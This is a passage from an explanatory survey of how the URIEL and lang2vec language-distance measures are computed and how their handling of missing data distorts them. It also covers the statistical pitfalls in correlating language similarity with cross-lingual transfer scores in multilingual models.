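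The databases also cover different languages. Of the 7,856 languages in DistaLs, just 437 have data for all 17 of its main measures.

### How URIEL turns descriptions into numbers

*URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) combined several databases so that researchers would not have to reconcile their formats. URIEL's grammatical features come from WALS, from a smaller database called Syntactic Structures of the World's Languages, and from Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages. Ethnologue describes grammar in prose, so Littell and colleagues searched its text automatically for stock phrases such as "SVO" or "adjective before noun". The sound inventories come from PHOIBLE. The 2017 paper did not use Grambank, which did not exist yet.

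The first step turns every feature into one or more yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. These are four of the syntactic features for three languages. Adpositions are words like *in* or *under*. They come before the noun in English but after it in Kazakh.

| Language | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
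| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A language that regularly uses both orders can have a 1 for each. A row of such numbers is the language's vector. URIEL has three sets of typological features, each with its own distance:

| Distance | Features | What they record | Languages with data | Values known for those languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 103 | Word order and other grammar | 2,654 | 34% |
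| Phonological | 28 | General properties of the sound system, such as syllable structure | 1,296 | 42% |
| Inventory | 158 | Whether the language has any sound of a given class, such as voiced uvulars | 1,715 | 100% |

The inventory set uses classes of sounds instead of exact symbols, so differences in notation should affect it less. The featural distance compares all 289 features together, but 186 of them, nearly two thirds, concern sounds and have no obvious bearing on a tagger that reads text.

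In the second step, URIEL merges the sources, which sometimes disagree. If one database has a 1 for a feature and another has a 0, the union gives 1, because one source with a 1 is enough, and the average gives 0.5. If neither database has a value, the value stays missing under both methods.

The third method, nearest-neighbour filling (kNN), also guesses the missing values. It finds the 10 languages closest to the one with the missing value, using an average of genealogical, geographic and typological distance, and takes a weighted vote among them. When Littell and colleagues hid known values and predicted them this way, 92.93% of the predictions were right. However, known values come disproportionately from well-documented languages, so the guesses may be worse for poorly documented ones, where users need them most. The filled tables cover 7,970 languages, and most of their values are predictions.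 By Littell and colleagues' counts, the sources supply about 11% of the syntactic values, 7% of the phonological ones and 22% of the inventory ones.

### Three distances between vectors

The final step compares two vectors. Cosine similarity, S, is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

When all values are 0 or 1, the numerator is the number of features for which both languages have a 1. In the table above, English and Malagasy have two 1s each and share one of them, so S = 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. Cosine distance is 1 − S, which is also 0.5 here.

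Angular distance uses the angle itself. Because no value is negative, the angle can't exceed 90 degrees, and URIEL rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

D(A, B) = (2/π) · arccos S(A, B)

English is 60 degrees from both Malagasy and Kazakh, which gives an angular distance of 0.67. Malagasy and Kazakh have no 1 in common, so both formulas give them the maximum distance of 1. Both distances rise whenever S falls, so they always rank language pairs in the same order.

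Gower's coefficient works differently. For yes/no features, Gower distance is the share of features on which the two languages differ, counting only features with a known value in both:

G(A, B) = (features known in both that differ) / (features known in both)

English and Malagasy differ on two of the four features, so G is 0.5. If we added a fifth feature that neither language has, G would fall to 0.4 because they would agree on it. The cosine would not change, since a pair of 0s adds nothing to its numerator or denominator.

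### The method behind URIEL's published distances

Users of lang2vec can download the vectors and compare them themselves, or look up a precomputed distance. The vectors mark a missing value with two hyphens, according to the software's Python Package Index page, *lang2vec*. A precomputed distance is a single number, so users can't tell from it how many values were missing.

Littell and colleagues did not explain how they calculated these distances. The lang2vec documentation describes cosine distance, while URIEL's documentation describes something equivalent to angular distance. In *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the method from the published distances. They recalculated the distances for all pairs of the 4,005 languages, using each formula with each way of merging the sources, and counted how many results matched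 the published values to two decimal places.

| Merging method | Formula | Syntactic | Phonological | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Angular | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Average | Angular | 89.8% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour | Angular | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Union | Cosine | 23.9% | 61.6% | 40.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour | Cosine | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

They concluded that URIEL most likely used the union with angular distance. The average does nearly as well because the sources seldom disagree, so the two methods give identical syntactic vectors for 95% of languages.

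Cosine distance is the wrong formula, but it matches many of the published inventory distances because about 63% of the languages have no inventory data. As a result, both languages lack data in about 40% of pairs. URIEL gives these pairs a distance of 0, and so does either formula when every empty vector is filled with the same values. When Toossi and colleagues left out languages with empty vectors, the inventory matches for cosine distance fell from 40% to 0.07%, while those for angular distance stayed at 98.5%. A few published distances still match none of the methods.

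These matches depend on two rules for missing values, which Toossi and colleagues also inferred. If a language has some data in a category, each missing value becomes 0. If it has no data in the category, every value becomes 1.

### What zero-filling does

Suppose language A has the values (1, 0, 1, 1) and language B has (1, 0, missing, missing). They agree on every feature known for both, so their Gower distance is 0. Zero-filling turns B into (1, 0, 0, 0). The vectors then share one 1, while A has three 1s and B has one, so the cosine similarity is S = 1/√3 = 0.58. Cosine distance is 0.42, and URIEL's angular distance is 0.61. All of this distance comes from treating missing values as absent features.

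If two languages have identical grammars but the database records only a fraction *f* of one language's 1s, the cosine between their vectors is √*f*. With half of the 1s recorded, the angular distance is 0.50, and with a quarter it is 0.67. URIEL puts the syntactic distance between English and French at 0.46, so a language with exactly the grammar of English but half its 1s missing would look more distant from English than French does. Gaps this large are normal. Among languages with any syntactic data, Toossi and colleagues found that the most common number of known features was 11 to 15, out of 103.

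This also distorts the ranking of source languages. A well-suited source can rank too low because linguists have described it less fully than the other candidates. Two poorly documented languages can look similar because the same short survey covered both and left the same features missing.

The problem is worse for languages with no data. Toossi and colleagues found that 1,251 of the 4,005 languages (31%) had no typological data at all. Syntactic data was missing entirely for 43% of languages, and phonological data for 73%. Since URIEL fills each empty vector with 1s, any two of these languages are at distance 0, as if they were identical. The cosine between an empty language and a documented one is √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of 1s that the documented language has among *n* features, so it depends only on the documented language. A developer looking for the nearest sources to an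 undocumented target would get the other undocumented languages first, followed by whichever documented language had the most 1s.

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) reports that URIEL puts Croatian and Serbian, which are largely mutually intelligible, at a phonological distance of 0.83 and an inventory distance of 0.68. English and French are closer in inventory, at 0.48. Khan and colleagues found no shared data for Croatian and Serbian in either category, so both distances probably come from comparing one documented language with a row of 1s. The rule gives a phonological distance of 0.83 when the documented language has two 1s among its 28 features.

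Errors occur in the other direction too. URIEL gives a featural distance of 0.00 between Cuna and Boruca, two languages of Central America, and exactly 0.80 between each of them and Quiche, a Mayan language of Guatemala. We would expect these distances if Cuna and Boruca both had empty vectors. Blaschke and colleagues also found that lang2vec returns the maximum distance for some languages, whichever language they are compared with.

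### Skipping the gaps

Because of these faults, Blaschke and colleagues took only the vectors from lang2vec and calculated Gower similarity themselves, skipping any feature that was missing for either language. Van der Goot and colleagues also skipped missing features but used cosine distance on the rest.

Skipping missing features has a weakness too, because a pair of languages with little shared data can easily get an extreme distance by chance. The Gower distance of 0 between languages A and B is based on only two features, and it would be 0.5 if B turned out to differ from A on the other two. Extreme distances decide which source language ranks first, so Blaschke and colleagues kept only pairs with at least half of the features known for both languages. DistaLs requires a quarter, according to its PyPI page. On average, Blaschke and colleagues' comparisons used 63% of the features for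 lang2vec syntax, 83% for Grambank, 84% for phonology and 100% for inventories.

A threshold leaves some language pairs without a distance, and most of these will involve poorly documented languages. A missing distance is inconvenient for a developer working on such a language, but it is safer than a distance that depends on how much linguists have written about the language.

### What URIEL+ changed

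URIEL+ is Khan and colleagues' revision of the database and its software. They added Grambank, newer data on the sounds of South American languages, and databases of ancient languages, pidgins and creoles, and English dialects. The number of languages with real typological data for calculating distances rose from 2,724 to 4,366. The software calculates each distance on request instead of looking it up, and lets users choose the features, sources and formula. It gives no distance for two languages with no data in common unless the user first fills in the missing data.

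Users can also get scores for how far to trust a distance. One, completeness, is 1 minus the average share of missing values in the two languages. For A and B above, it is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A low score is a useful warning, but completeness doesn't measure how much the known features overlap. If half of the features were known for each language, the score would be 0.5 whether the two languages had all of those known features in common or only one.

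Adding databases has not filled much more of the table, because each one adds features as well as languages. After the merger, 87% of the values in URIEL+ were missing. The default method is still union with angular distance.

The new data also changed what the featural distance measures. Of the 800 features in URIEL+, 607 concern grammar and 193 concern sounds. Grammar now makes up about three quarters of the features, up from about a third. Featural distances from the two versions therefore measure rather different things, and a change in the correlation with transfer may come from this shift instead of better data.

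It is uncertain how much closer the new distances are to those that linguists calculate. Khan and colleagues compared both versions with a measure that Hammarström and O'Connor had applied to languages of Central and South America. The measure is a modified Gower coefficient that accounts for dependence between features. Across 20 language pairs, the rank correlation was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

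Khan and colleagues also tested ways of filling gaps by hiding a fifth of the known values and predicting them. The best method was SoftImpute, which finds a small number of patterns that account for most of the table and uses them to fill in the missing values. It got 88.8% of the hidden values right, compared with 86.8% for nearest neighbours, but using each feature's average already got 80.2% right. SoftImpute also missed 27% of the 1s.

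### Filled gaps and the family tree

Filling gaps from related languages creates a different problem. Littell and colleagues give the example of Slovak, for which none of URIEL's sources had usable syntactic data. They reasoned that Slovak was probably very similar to Czech and somewhat similar to the other West Slavic languages. This is a sensible guess, but a small distance between Slovak and Czech would then mainly reflect that the two are related, because the method used their relatedness to fill in the data.

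A correlation between transfer scores and typological distances based on filled-in values may therefore partly be a correlation with genealogy and geography. *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction* (Malaviya, Neubig and Littell, 2017) describes URIEL's neighbours as the nearest languages on the map and in the family tree. Toossi and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Ponti and colleagues, who noticed that URIEL's predicted WALS values cluster because of this reliance on families.

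*A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023) tested how well different measures assign languages to their families, and found that URIEL's typological features did about as well as word lists. However, it used the nearest-neighbour version of the features, in which some values had already been taken from related languages, and this affects the conclusion. The result may partly reflect real grammatical similarity between related languages, but this test can't show how much.

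DistaLs calculates the same cosine distance with and without filled values, so it shows how filling affects individual pairs of languages. Filling reduces the distance between Western Frisian and Danish from 0.160 to 0.120 and increases the distance between Dutch and Mandarin from 0.317 to 0.338. Both changes are consistent with filling making related languages look more alike and unrelated languages less alike, but two pairs are too few to establish a general pattern.

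In *Simple Additions, Substantial Gains*, Shipton, Ng and colleagues (2025) take the approach further in an extension of URIEL+. They fill in missing values by copying them down the family tree from each parent to its children, which provides values for up to 26,449 languages and dialects. They justify this by noting that parents and children agree on 89.8% of the typological values known for both. Two dialects with the same parent and no data of their own would get identical vectors, so the typological distance between them would be 0 and would add no information beyond the family tree.

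Grammar and ancestry overlap even when missing values are left blank, as they were in Blaschke and colleagues' data. There, Grambank similarity had a correlation of 0.56 with the family-tree score and 0.57 with lexical similarity. That leaves a good deal of variation in grammar that ancestry doesn't account for. A study of whether grammar matters in its own right has to rely on that variation, and filling in missing values from related languages reduces it.

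One compromise is to start from a more complete database and fill in fewer missing values. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* dropped every Grambank feature that was missing for more than a quarter of languages, and every language that was missing more than a quarter of its features, which left only 4% of the remaining values to fill in. This again reduces coverage of the least documented languages. Filled-in values do less harm when the goal is only to pick a good source language, not to explain why it works, though the family tree might have led to the same choice with less effort.

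### One distance or separate features

A single distance gives every feature the same weight, whatever the task. It also counts some facts several times. For example, English normally uses subject–verb–object order and Turkish uses subject–object–verb, so they differ on the features for those two orders and again on the features for whether the object comes before or after the verb. In *Modality Matching Matters*, Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out that treating such features as independent inflates the distance between languages. They group correlated features and replace each group with a single hidden variable.

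Another remedy is to drop some of the features. In *Less is More*, Ng, Hoang and Lee (2025) tried four automatic methods for selecting 100 to 700 of URIEL+'s 800 features. They compared the resulting distances with Hammarström and O'Connor's measure for 28 language pairs. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 with all 800 features and 0.36 with the best selection, which had 300. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and trying several methods and sizes makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The safer conclusion is that more than half of the features can be removed without visible harm.

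Dolicki and Spanakis had already argued for separate features in 2021. They fine-tuned XLM-R in every available language on tagging (28 languages), entity recognition (37) and natural language inference (15), and tested each model on the other languages. They then trained simple statistical models to predict these scores, either from the individual WALS features of both languages or from URIEL's syntactic distance alone. The table gives the typical error of the predictions (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

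| Task | Separate WALS features | One syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 4.2 | 10 |
| Named entity recognition | 4.7 | 12 |
| Natural language inference | 0.8 | 4 |

They concluded that separate features predict transfer far better than one distance. But the comparison is uneven, because a model given the features of both languages can forecast scores from the target alone, which doesn't help to rank sources. In tagging, the best source for Korean reached 63.0% and the best for Italian 93.5%. A few WALS features are enough to tell those two targets apart, whereas a single distance doesn't identify the target. In entity recognition, one of the most important features was the order of numeral and noun in the target language. The lower errors are therefore weak evidence that separate features would pick a better source.

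The finding that different tasks depend on different features is more useful, and it is plausible for tagging. Word-order features alone predict tagging scores slightly better than all the features together, with an error of 4.0 points. For inference, word order ranked only fourth among the groups of features. One feature that stood out for inference was whether the source language's pronouns mark politeness, as they do in Hindi, Urdu, Thai and Vietnamese. It is hard to see why this would affect how well a model judges whether one sentence implies another. With 15 languages and well over a hundred features, some feature is bound to separate the better sources from the worse ones by chance.

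Dolicki and Spanakis also drew rules of thumb from their results, such as avoiding source languages that put the object before the verb and relative clauses before the noun, a group that includes Basque, Telugu, Tamil and Turkish. But Korean belongs to the same group, and in their results the two best sources for tagging it were Basque and Telugu. The rule is based only on the source language, and it probably emerged because most of the target languages in the study have a different word order.

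## How to correlate similarity with transfer scores

A table of similarities has the same layout as a transfer matrix, so every language pair has both a similarity and a score. Calculating a single correlation over all the pairs can make a useless similarity measure look good, or hide or reverse a real relation. It can also give a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relation) far smaller than the evidence justifies. Each step below removes one of these errors.

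### Dropping same-language pairs

The same-language scores on the diagonal of a transfer matrix are usually the highest, and every measure gives a language the maximum similarity to itself, so the diagonal alone produces a correlation. For example, a measure that is 1 when source and target are the same language and 0 otherwise has a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the 16 cells of the tagging table by Pires and colleagues. Yet it is 0 in all 12 transfer cells, so it can't predict how their scores differ. *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) left out English–English results for this reason.

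In *Language Models Are Polyglots*, Eronen, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026) published correlations both with and without the diagonal. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R in English, German, Danish, Polish, Russian, Croatian, Japanese and Korean, and tested every model in all eight languages. The tasks were dependency parsing, named entity recognition, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and detecting abusive language.

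They compared four measures. eLinguistics compares the consonants in a fixed set of words, EzGlot compares vocabularies, and a third measure averages six distances from lang2vec. The fourth, qWALS ("quantified WALS"), is their own. It takes every WALS feature with a known value for both languages, places the feature's possible values on a scale from 0 to 1 in the order WALS lists them, and averages the differences between the two languages. English is 0.109 from Danish and 0.252 from Japanese. A scale suits a feature such as the number of grammatical cases, but the possible orders of subject, object and verb have no natural ranking. A second version of qWALS avoids this problem by counting every mismatch equally.

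The table gives the Pearson correlations for the first version, with the signs reversed because qWALS is a distance. A positive correlation therefore means that more similar languages transfer better.

| Task | XLM-R, all 64 pairs | XLM-R, 56 transfer pairs | mBERT, all 64 pairs | mBERT, 56 transfer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Named entity recognition | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
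| Abusive language | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Eight of the 64 cells accounted for much of the apparent relation in every task except parsing. Without them, the strongest correlation for any of the four original measures, a Spearman correlation of 0.897 between eLinguistics and XLM-R's parsing scores, fell only to 0.848. At the other extreme, EzGlot's Pearson correlation with mBERT's scores on abusive language fell from 0.76 to −0.06.

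The correlation for parsing probably held up because parsing transfer scores vary so much. XLM-R scores between 60% and 82% when transferring from one European language to another, but below 20% for every pair that includes Japanese, except Japanese to Korean. The correlation therefore depends heavily on Japanese and Korean. Among the six European languages alone, it drops from 0.74 to about 0.49.

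Papers don't always make clear whether they dropped the diagonal, but the p-value can give it away. The usual test depends only on the correlation *r* and the number of pairs *n*:

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* compares nine languages on a task that labels each sentence of an abstract with a category such as background, method or result. The paper describes its correlations as covering the 72 transfer pairs. For linguistic proximity and Gemma2-2B, it reports r = 0.278 and p = 0.012, but with 72 pairs, p would be 0.018. The reported value fits 81 pairs, which suggests that the calculation included the nine same-language pairs. The figures for mBERT (r = 0.087, p = 0.438) also fit 81 pairs better than 72.

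Eronen and colleagues also wanted to show that similarity causes better transfer. They asked three linguists 769 questions of the form "Is Polish more similar to Korean or to Latvian?", covering 30 languages. The linguists agreed with qWALS on 71% to 77% of the questions and with lang2vec on 66% to 72%. Eronen and colleagues argue that the agreement between the linguists' judgements, the computed similarities and the transfer scores, which were all measured independently, supports a causal link.

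The survey is decent evidence that qWALS captures what linguists mean by similarity, though weaker evidence than the paper's statistics suggest. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.755 for the linguist who agreed with qWALS most often. But guessing between two options is right half the time, and correcting for that gives a kappa of about 0.53. The three-way agreement also doesn't establish the causal claim, because anything that makes related languages transfer well, such as plentiful pretraining text for European languages, would produce the same agreement.

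### Comparing sources within each target

Some targets get low scores from every source. The test sentences may be longer or on harder subjects, or the model may know the language poorly. This target effect has nothing to do with which source is better, but it can dominate a correlation over the whole matrix. Suppose a study has two targets with two sources each:

| Target | Similarity to source | Score |
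|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 80 |
| A | 0.4 | 90 |
| B | 0.6 | 40 |
| B | 0.8 | 50 |

For both targets, the more similar source scores 10 points higher. But the Pearson correlation over all four rows is −0.76, because B is a hard target that happens to have similar sources. A developer who trusted this correlation would choose the less similar source and lose 10 points on either target.

The remedy is to calculate a separate correlation for each target, over its sources only, and average the results. With *T* targets and r(t) for the correlation at target *t*:

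within-target r = (1/T) · Σ r(t)

In the example, the average correlation is 1. Another option is to subtract each target's average similarity and average score from its rows, then compute one correlation over the pooled rows from all targets. In the example, the similarities become −0.1 and +0.1 and the scores become −5 and +5, so the correlation is again 1. Pooling gives more weight to targets whose sources vary a lot, while averaging gives every target the same weight.

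Blaschke and colleagues average within-target correlations because their test treebanks are not comparable. Longer sentences give a parser more possible structures to choose from, and languages differ in how much grammatical information they express in a single word. Blaschke and colleagues also count any correlation with a p-value of 0.05 or more as 0 before averaging, which affects comparisons with other studies. With 70 sources, a correlation has to reach only about 0.24 to count, but with 7 it has to reach 0.75, so the same rule would give much lower averages in a small study.

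Real data don't always reverse as neatly as the example, but the two methods can still give different results. For qWALS and XLM-R parsing, the pooled correlation is 0.74 and the average within-target correlation is 0.63. The within-target correlation is between 0.77 and 0.91 for seven of the eight targets, but −0.90 for Korean. Japanese is by far the most similar language to Korean by qWALS, but it is the worst source, with a score of 31.7% compared with 40.5% for German. Always choosing the most similar source by qWALS would lose 8.8 points on Korean and at most 0.2 on any other target. Neither the pooled correlation nor the average shows this, so a study should also report the correlation for each target.

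Other groupings can cause the same problem. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* tested three models on entity recognition in 12 African languages. One of its measures, the cosine gap, is how much more similar a model's representations are for a sentence and its translation than for an arbitrary pair of sentences. The Spearman correlation between cosine gap and transfer was positive within each model (0.37, 0.51 and 0.60) but −0.18 over all three together, because the model AfriBERTa had the largest gaps and the lowest scores. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Separating the models solved only part of the problem, since each model's correlation still pools all its target languages, as do the correlations that Philippy and colleagues report for prompted models.

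### Checking the source models

Comparing sources within a target removes target effects but not source effects. A source with a small or badly annotated training set will transfer poorly to every target. If it is also unlike most of the targets, differences in data quality will look like an effect of similarity.

In the study of sentence roles in abstracts, transfer scores had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.86, depending on the model, with how well the source model did in its own language. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which estimate the relation between similarity *x* and transfer *y* with a third quantity *z*, here the source's own score, held constant:

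r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) · (1 − r(yz)²)]

One measure combined six comparisons of how abstracts in the two languages are organised, such as how often each role occurs. Its correlation with transfer fell from 0.37 to 0.15 for mBERT and from 0.31 to 0.08 for Gemma, but only from 0.34 to 0.27 for Qwen. Linguistic proximity, calculated from lang2vec, had no significant partial correlation in any model.

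So the same-language scores are still a useful check on the sources. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows what can happen without this check. In each of 17 languages, he trained a small classifier on the internal representations of a multilingual model, XGLM-1.7B, to tell sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from sentences with an agreement error. He then tested each classifier in the other 16 languages. Accuracy fell as URIEL's syntactic distance rose, with a correlation of −0.66.

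However, the classifiers for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own languages, so they had nothing to transfer. These are also four of the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample. Without them, the correlation was −0.47, and distance accounted for 22% of the variance instead of 43%. The failed classifiers may explain this drop, but leaving out the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens almost any correlation. Rahbar concludes that his data can't separate the two explanations. A study with working classifiers for more distant languages could separate them.

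### Allowing for pairs that share a language

The formula for *t* assumes that the pairs are independent. Rahbar's 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs, and each language appears in 32 of them, 16 times as source and 16 times as target. An unusual Turkish test set would affect all 16 results with Turkish as the target. Treating the pairs as independent makes p-values too small and confidence intervals too narrow. The study of abstracts has the same problem and includes a warning that its p-values are probably too small.

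The Mantel test corrects the p-value by shuffling languages instead of pairs. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which used the test to compare judgements of word similarity with typological databases, describes it as taking account of the dependence among pairwise distances. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between the similarity table and the transfer matrix, without the diagonals.
2. Shuffle the language names in one of the tables, moving each language's row and column together. Turkish might now have the similarities of Danish, but they are still one real language's similarities to all the others.
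3. Recalculate the correlation and repeat many times, typically 10,000.
4. Count the shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. With *N* shuffles and *k* such results, p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

Rahbar's correlation between distance and transfer easily passed this test, since none of 10,000 shuffles matched it, but a second result failed. Rahbar also took the direction in the model's internal representations that separates correct from incorrect agreement in one language, and added it while the model processed another language. This strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the benefit seemed to shrink with distance (r = −0.22). Treating the 272 language pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, but shuffling the 17 languages gave p = 0.155, which is no evidence of a trend.

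The test can establish little from a very small matrix. The table by Pires and colleagues has two Germanic and two Romance languages, and shared branch has a correlation of 0.36 with the transfer scores. Four languages can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3, even though the real division fits the scores best.

The Mantel test corrects the p-value, not the correlation itself, so if target effects have distorted the correlation, researchers should subtract each target's average before running the test. If the source languages are different from the target languages, they can shuffle only the source names. The test also treats languages as interchangeable, which they aren't if, for example, half the sample is Romance, and 17 languages from a few families amount to fewer than 17 independent cases.

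Bootstrapping by language gives a confidence interval for the correlation. The researcher randomly draws as many languages as the sample contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation from the pairs among them. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Rahbar's full sample, it ran from −0.79 to −0.50. For the 13 languages with working classifiers, it ran from −0.77 to +0.18, although the Mantel test on the same 13 gave p = 0.025. Rahbar reads this as support for the direction of the relation but not its size, which seems right for so few languages.

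### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can deal with source effects, target effects and several similarity measures at once. In its simplest form, the score for source *s* and target *t* is

score(s,t) = a + b · similarity(s,t) + u(s) + v(t) + error

The coefficient *b* is the number of points gained when similarity rises by one unit. u(s) adjusts for the source and is positive if that source does well on most targets, and v(t) adjusts for the target. The model treats the adjustments as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they spread. This pulls the estimates for languages with little data towards the average.

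In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain why random terms matter for significance. They tested generative models on the same mathematical word problems in 15 languages, and predicted whether each answer would be correct from the model's size, the amount of web text in the language, its distance from English in URIEL's syntactic features, and other factors. They included random terms for the language, the problem, the model and its family, and each combination of model and language. Without the term for language, thousands of answers in Marathi would count as separate observations about the effect of Marathi grammar, rather than roughly as one language out of 15.

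In one study, the odds of a correct answer were about 22% lower for a language one standard deviation further from English. But each language has only one distance from English, so the distance is just another property of the target, and this design can't compare different source languages for the same target. The result therefore doesn't indicate whether a developer working on Marathi should use Hindi or English examples.

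Blaschke and colleagues fitted one model per experiment, covering many sources, with random effects for source and target and all the similarity measures entered together. Such a model needs a value for every measure, so the tagging and parsing models used only 19 of the 70 sources and 31 of the 153 targets. These are mostly well-documented languages, and a coefficient estimated on them may not hold for the rest.

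A random target term doesn't always remove target effects completely either, because the model assumes that the adjustments are unrelated to similarity. In the example of targets A and B, the harder target has the more similar sources, so the adjustments and similarity are strongly related. Subtracting each target's average similarity beforehand avoids this problem, as does estimating a separate fixed adjustment for every target.

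### Overlapping measures, small samples and many tests

Regression coefficients can be misleading when the model includes closely related measures, such as lexical similarity and the family-tree score, which have a correlation of 0.87. In Blaschke and colleagues' model of parsing scores, the coefficient is 0.36 for the tree score and −0.13 for lexical similarity. The negative coefficient describes the few language pairs whose words are more similar than their place in the family tree would predict. It doesn't mean that languages with more similar words generally transfer worse. To test whether a measure adds anything, Blaschke and colleagues compared the fit of the model with and without it. This makes the significance tests more trustworthy than the coefficients, which they warn readers to interpret with care.

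Overlap also matters when several measures seem to support the same conclusion. In the study of African languages, two measures of how often a model matches a sentence to its translation had a correlation of 0.97. If both predict transfer, their results count as one finding, and a researcher needs to calculate only one of them.

Small samples leave correlations very uncertain. If a correlation over 7 sources is 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.91. With 70 sources, it runs from 0.30 to 0.66. The African study had only 30 pairs for sentiment analysis and reports that it could reliably detect only correlations above 0.36. But 0.36 is just the smallest correlation that counts as significant with 30 pairs, and a true correlation of that size would be missed about half the time. A true correlation would have to be about 0.49 to be detected four times out of five, and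 that assumes the 30 pairs are independent, though they came from only six languages. The lack of significant correlations for sentiment is therefore no evidence that the measures fail there. Both this study and Eronen and colleagues' trained each model only once, so some of the variation in scores is random.

The similarities can also be based on small samples. Danish and English have known values in common for only 29% of WALS features, compared with 81% for English and Russian. To account for this, Eronen and colleagues multiplied similarity (1 minus the qWALS distance) by the share of features known for both languages. The result no longer predicted transfer. With XLM-R, its correlation with the scores was 0.06 for abusive language, 0.12 for sentiment, −0.14 for parsing and −0.46 for entity recognition. The weighting had made it a measure of how thoroughly linguists have described each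 language. For example, English's similarity to Danish drops from 0.89 to 0.26, while its similarity to Korean drops only from 0.79 to 0.58, so Korean now looks much closer to English than Danish does. Missing features make a distance less certain, which is a reason to widen its confidence interval rather than lower the similarity.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, one test in 20 will be significant by chance when there is no relation, so running many tests creates false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Eronen and colleagues had four measures, four tasks and two models, or 32 tests, so their threshold was 0.05/32 = 0.00156. They say that most of their correlations pass it, which is true only if same-language pairs are included. Of the 32 Pearson correlations, 28 pass with those pairs and only 9 without them, 6 of which are for parsing. Even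 these 9 results rely on p-values that treat the 56 remaining pairs as independent.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, because their tests then tend to give the same result. Researchers can instead extend the Mantel test by recording the strongest correlation across all the measures after each shuffle, then comparing the real correlations with those maximums.

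Choosing features by trial and error means running many more tests, which papers rarely count. Eronen and colleagues tried to improve qWALS by removing features one at a time as long as the correlation with transfer kept getting stronger. For parsing, it rose from 0.77 with 169 features to 0.99 with 75. For sentiment, it rose from 0.36 to 0.80 with 21 features. They suggest that the 75 features can predict parsing transfer almost perfectly, but acknowledge that the result needs cross-validation. Cross-validation is necessary because they chose the features using the same scores they then tried to predict. Eight languages have only 28 distinct distances between them, and with 169 features to choose from, some combination is likely to fit the scores closely by chance. The p-value for sentiment before the selection is also consistent with 64 pairs, not 56, so the same-language pairs seem to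 have been included again.

A fairer test predicts results for languages that were not used to choose the features. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 languages in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, using 387 features from Grambank and WALS. Their scores measure how much pretraining on one language helps another, which is a different kind of transfer, but the statistical problem is the same. They left out one language at a time, fitted a model to the pairs among the rest, and predicted the pairs that included the missing language. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.705, and a bootstrap by source language gave an interval from 0.51 to 0.82.

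However, they had chosen the features and settings using all 24 languages. When they redid this choice for each held-out language without using that language, the correlation fell to 0.58. It was about 0.41 for pairs in which the model had seen neither language, which is the relevant figure for a new language with untested sources. Splitting the pairs at random would have hidden the drop, because nearly every language would have appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

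### A checklist for a reported correlation

- With *k* languages serving as both sources and targets, there are k(k − 1) transfer pairs. If *n* is larger by *k*, the figure includes same-language pairs and is probably too high.
- For choosing a source, look for a within-target correlation, preferably with the figure for each target. A pooled one may not even have the right sign.
- Check that the source models work in their own languages, and that the study has allowed for some sources being better all round.
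- Count languages, not pairs. Ignore a p-value from hundreds of pairs unless the researchers shuffled or resampled whole languages, or used suitable random terms.
- See whether the correlation survives without the one or two most unusual languages.
- Don't interpret the coefficients of closely related measures one by one.
- Multiply the p-value by the number of combinations of measure, task and model that the researchers tried. If it is then above 0.05, treat the result as a lead to follow up.
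- If the researchers selected features or tuned settings, accept only a result for languages that they kept out of the selection.

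## Which measures correlate with transfer on which tasks

The similarity measure that correlates best with transfer depends on the task and the type of input the model gets. Blaschke and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, comparing ten measures on three tasks with 263 languages from 33 families. Most earlier studies covered either many languages or several tasks, but not both, so when two of them disagreed, it was hard to tell whether the difference came from the languages or the tasks.

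### Ten measures on three tasks

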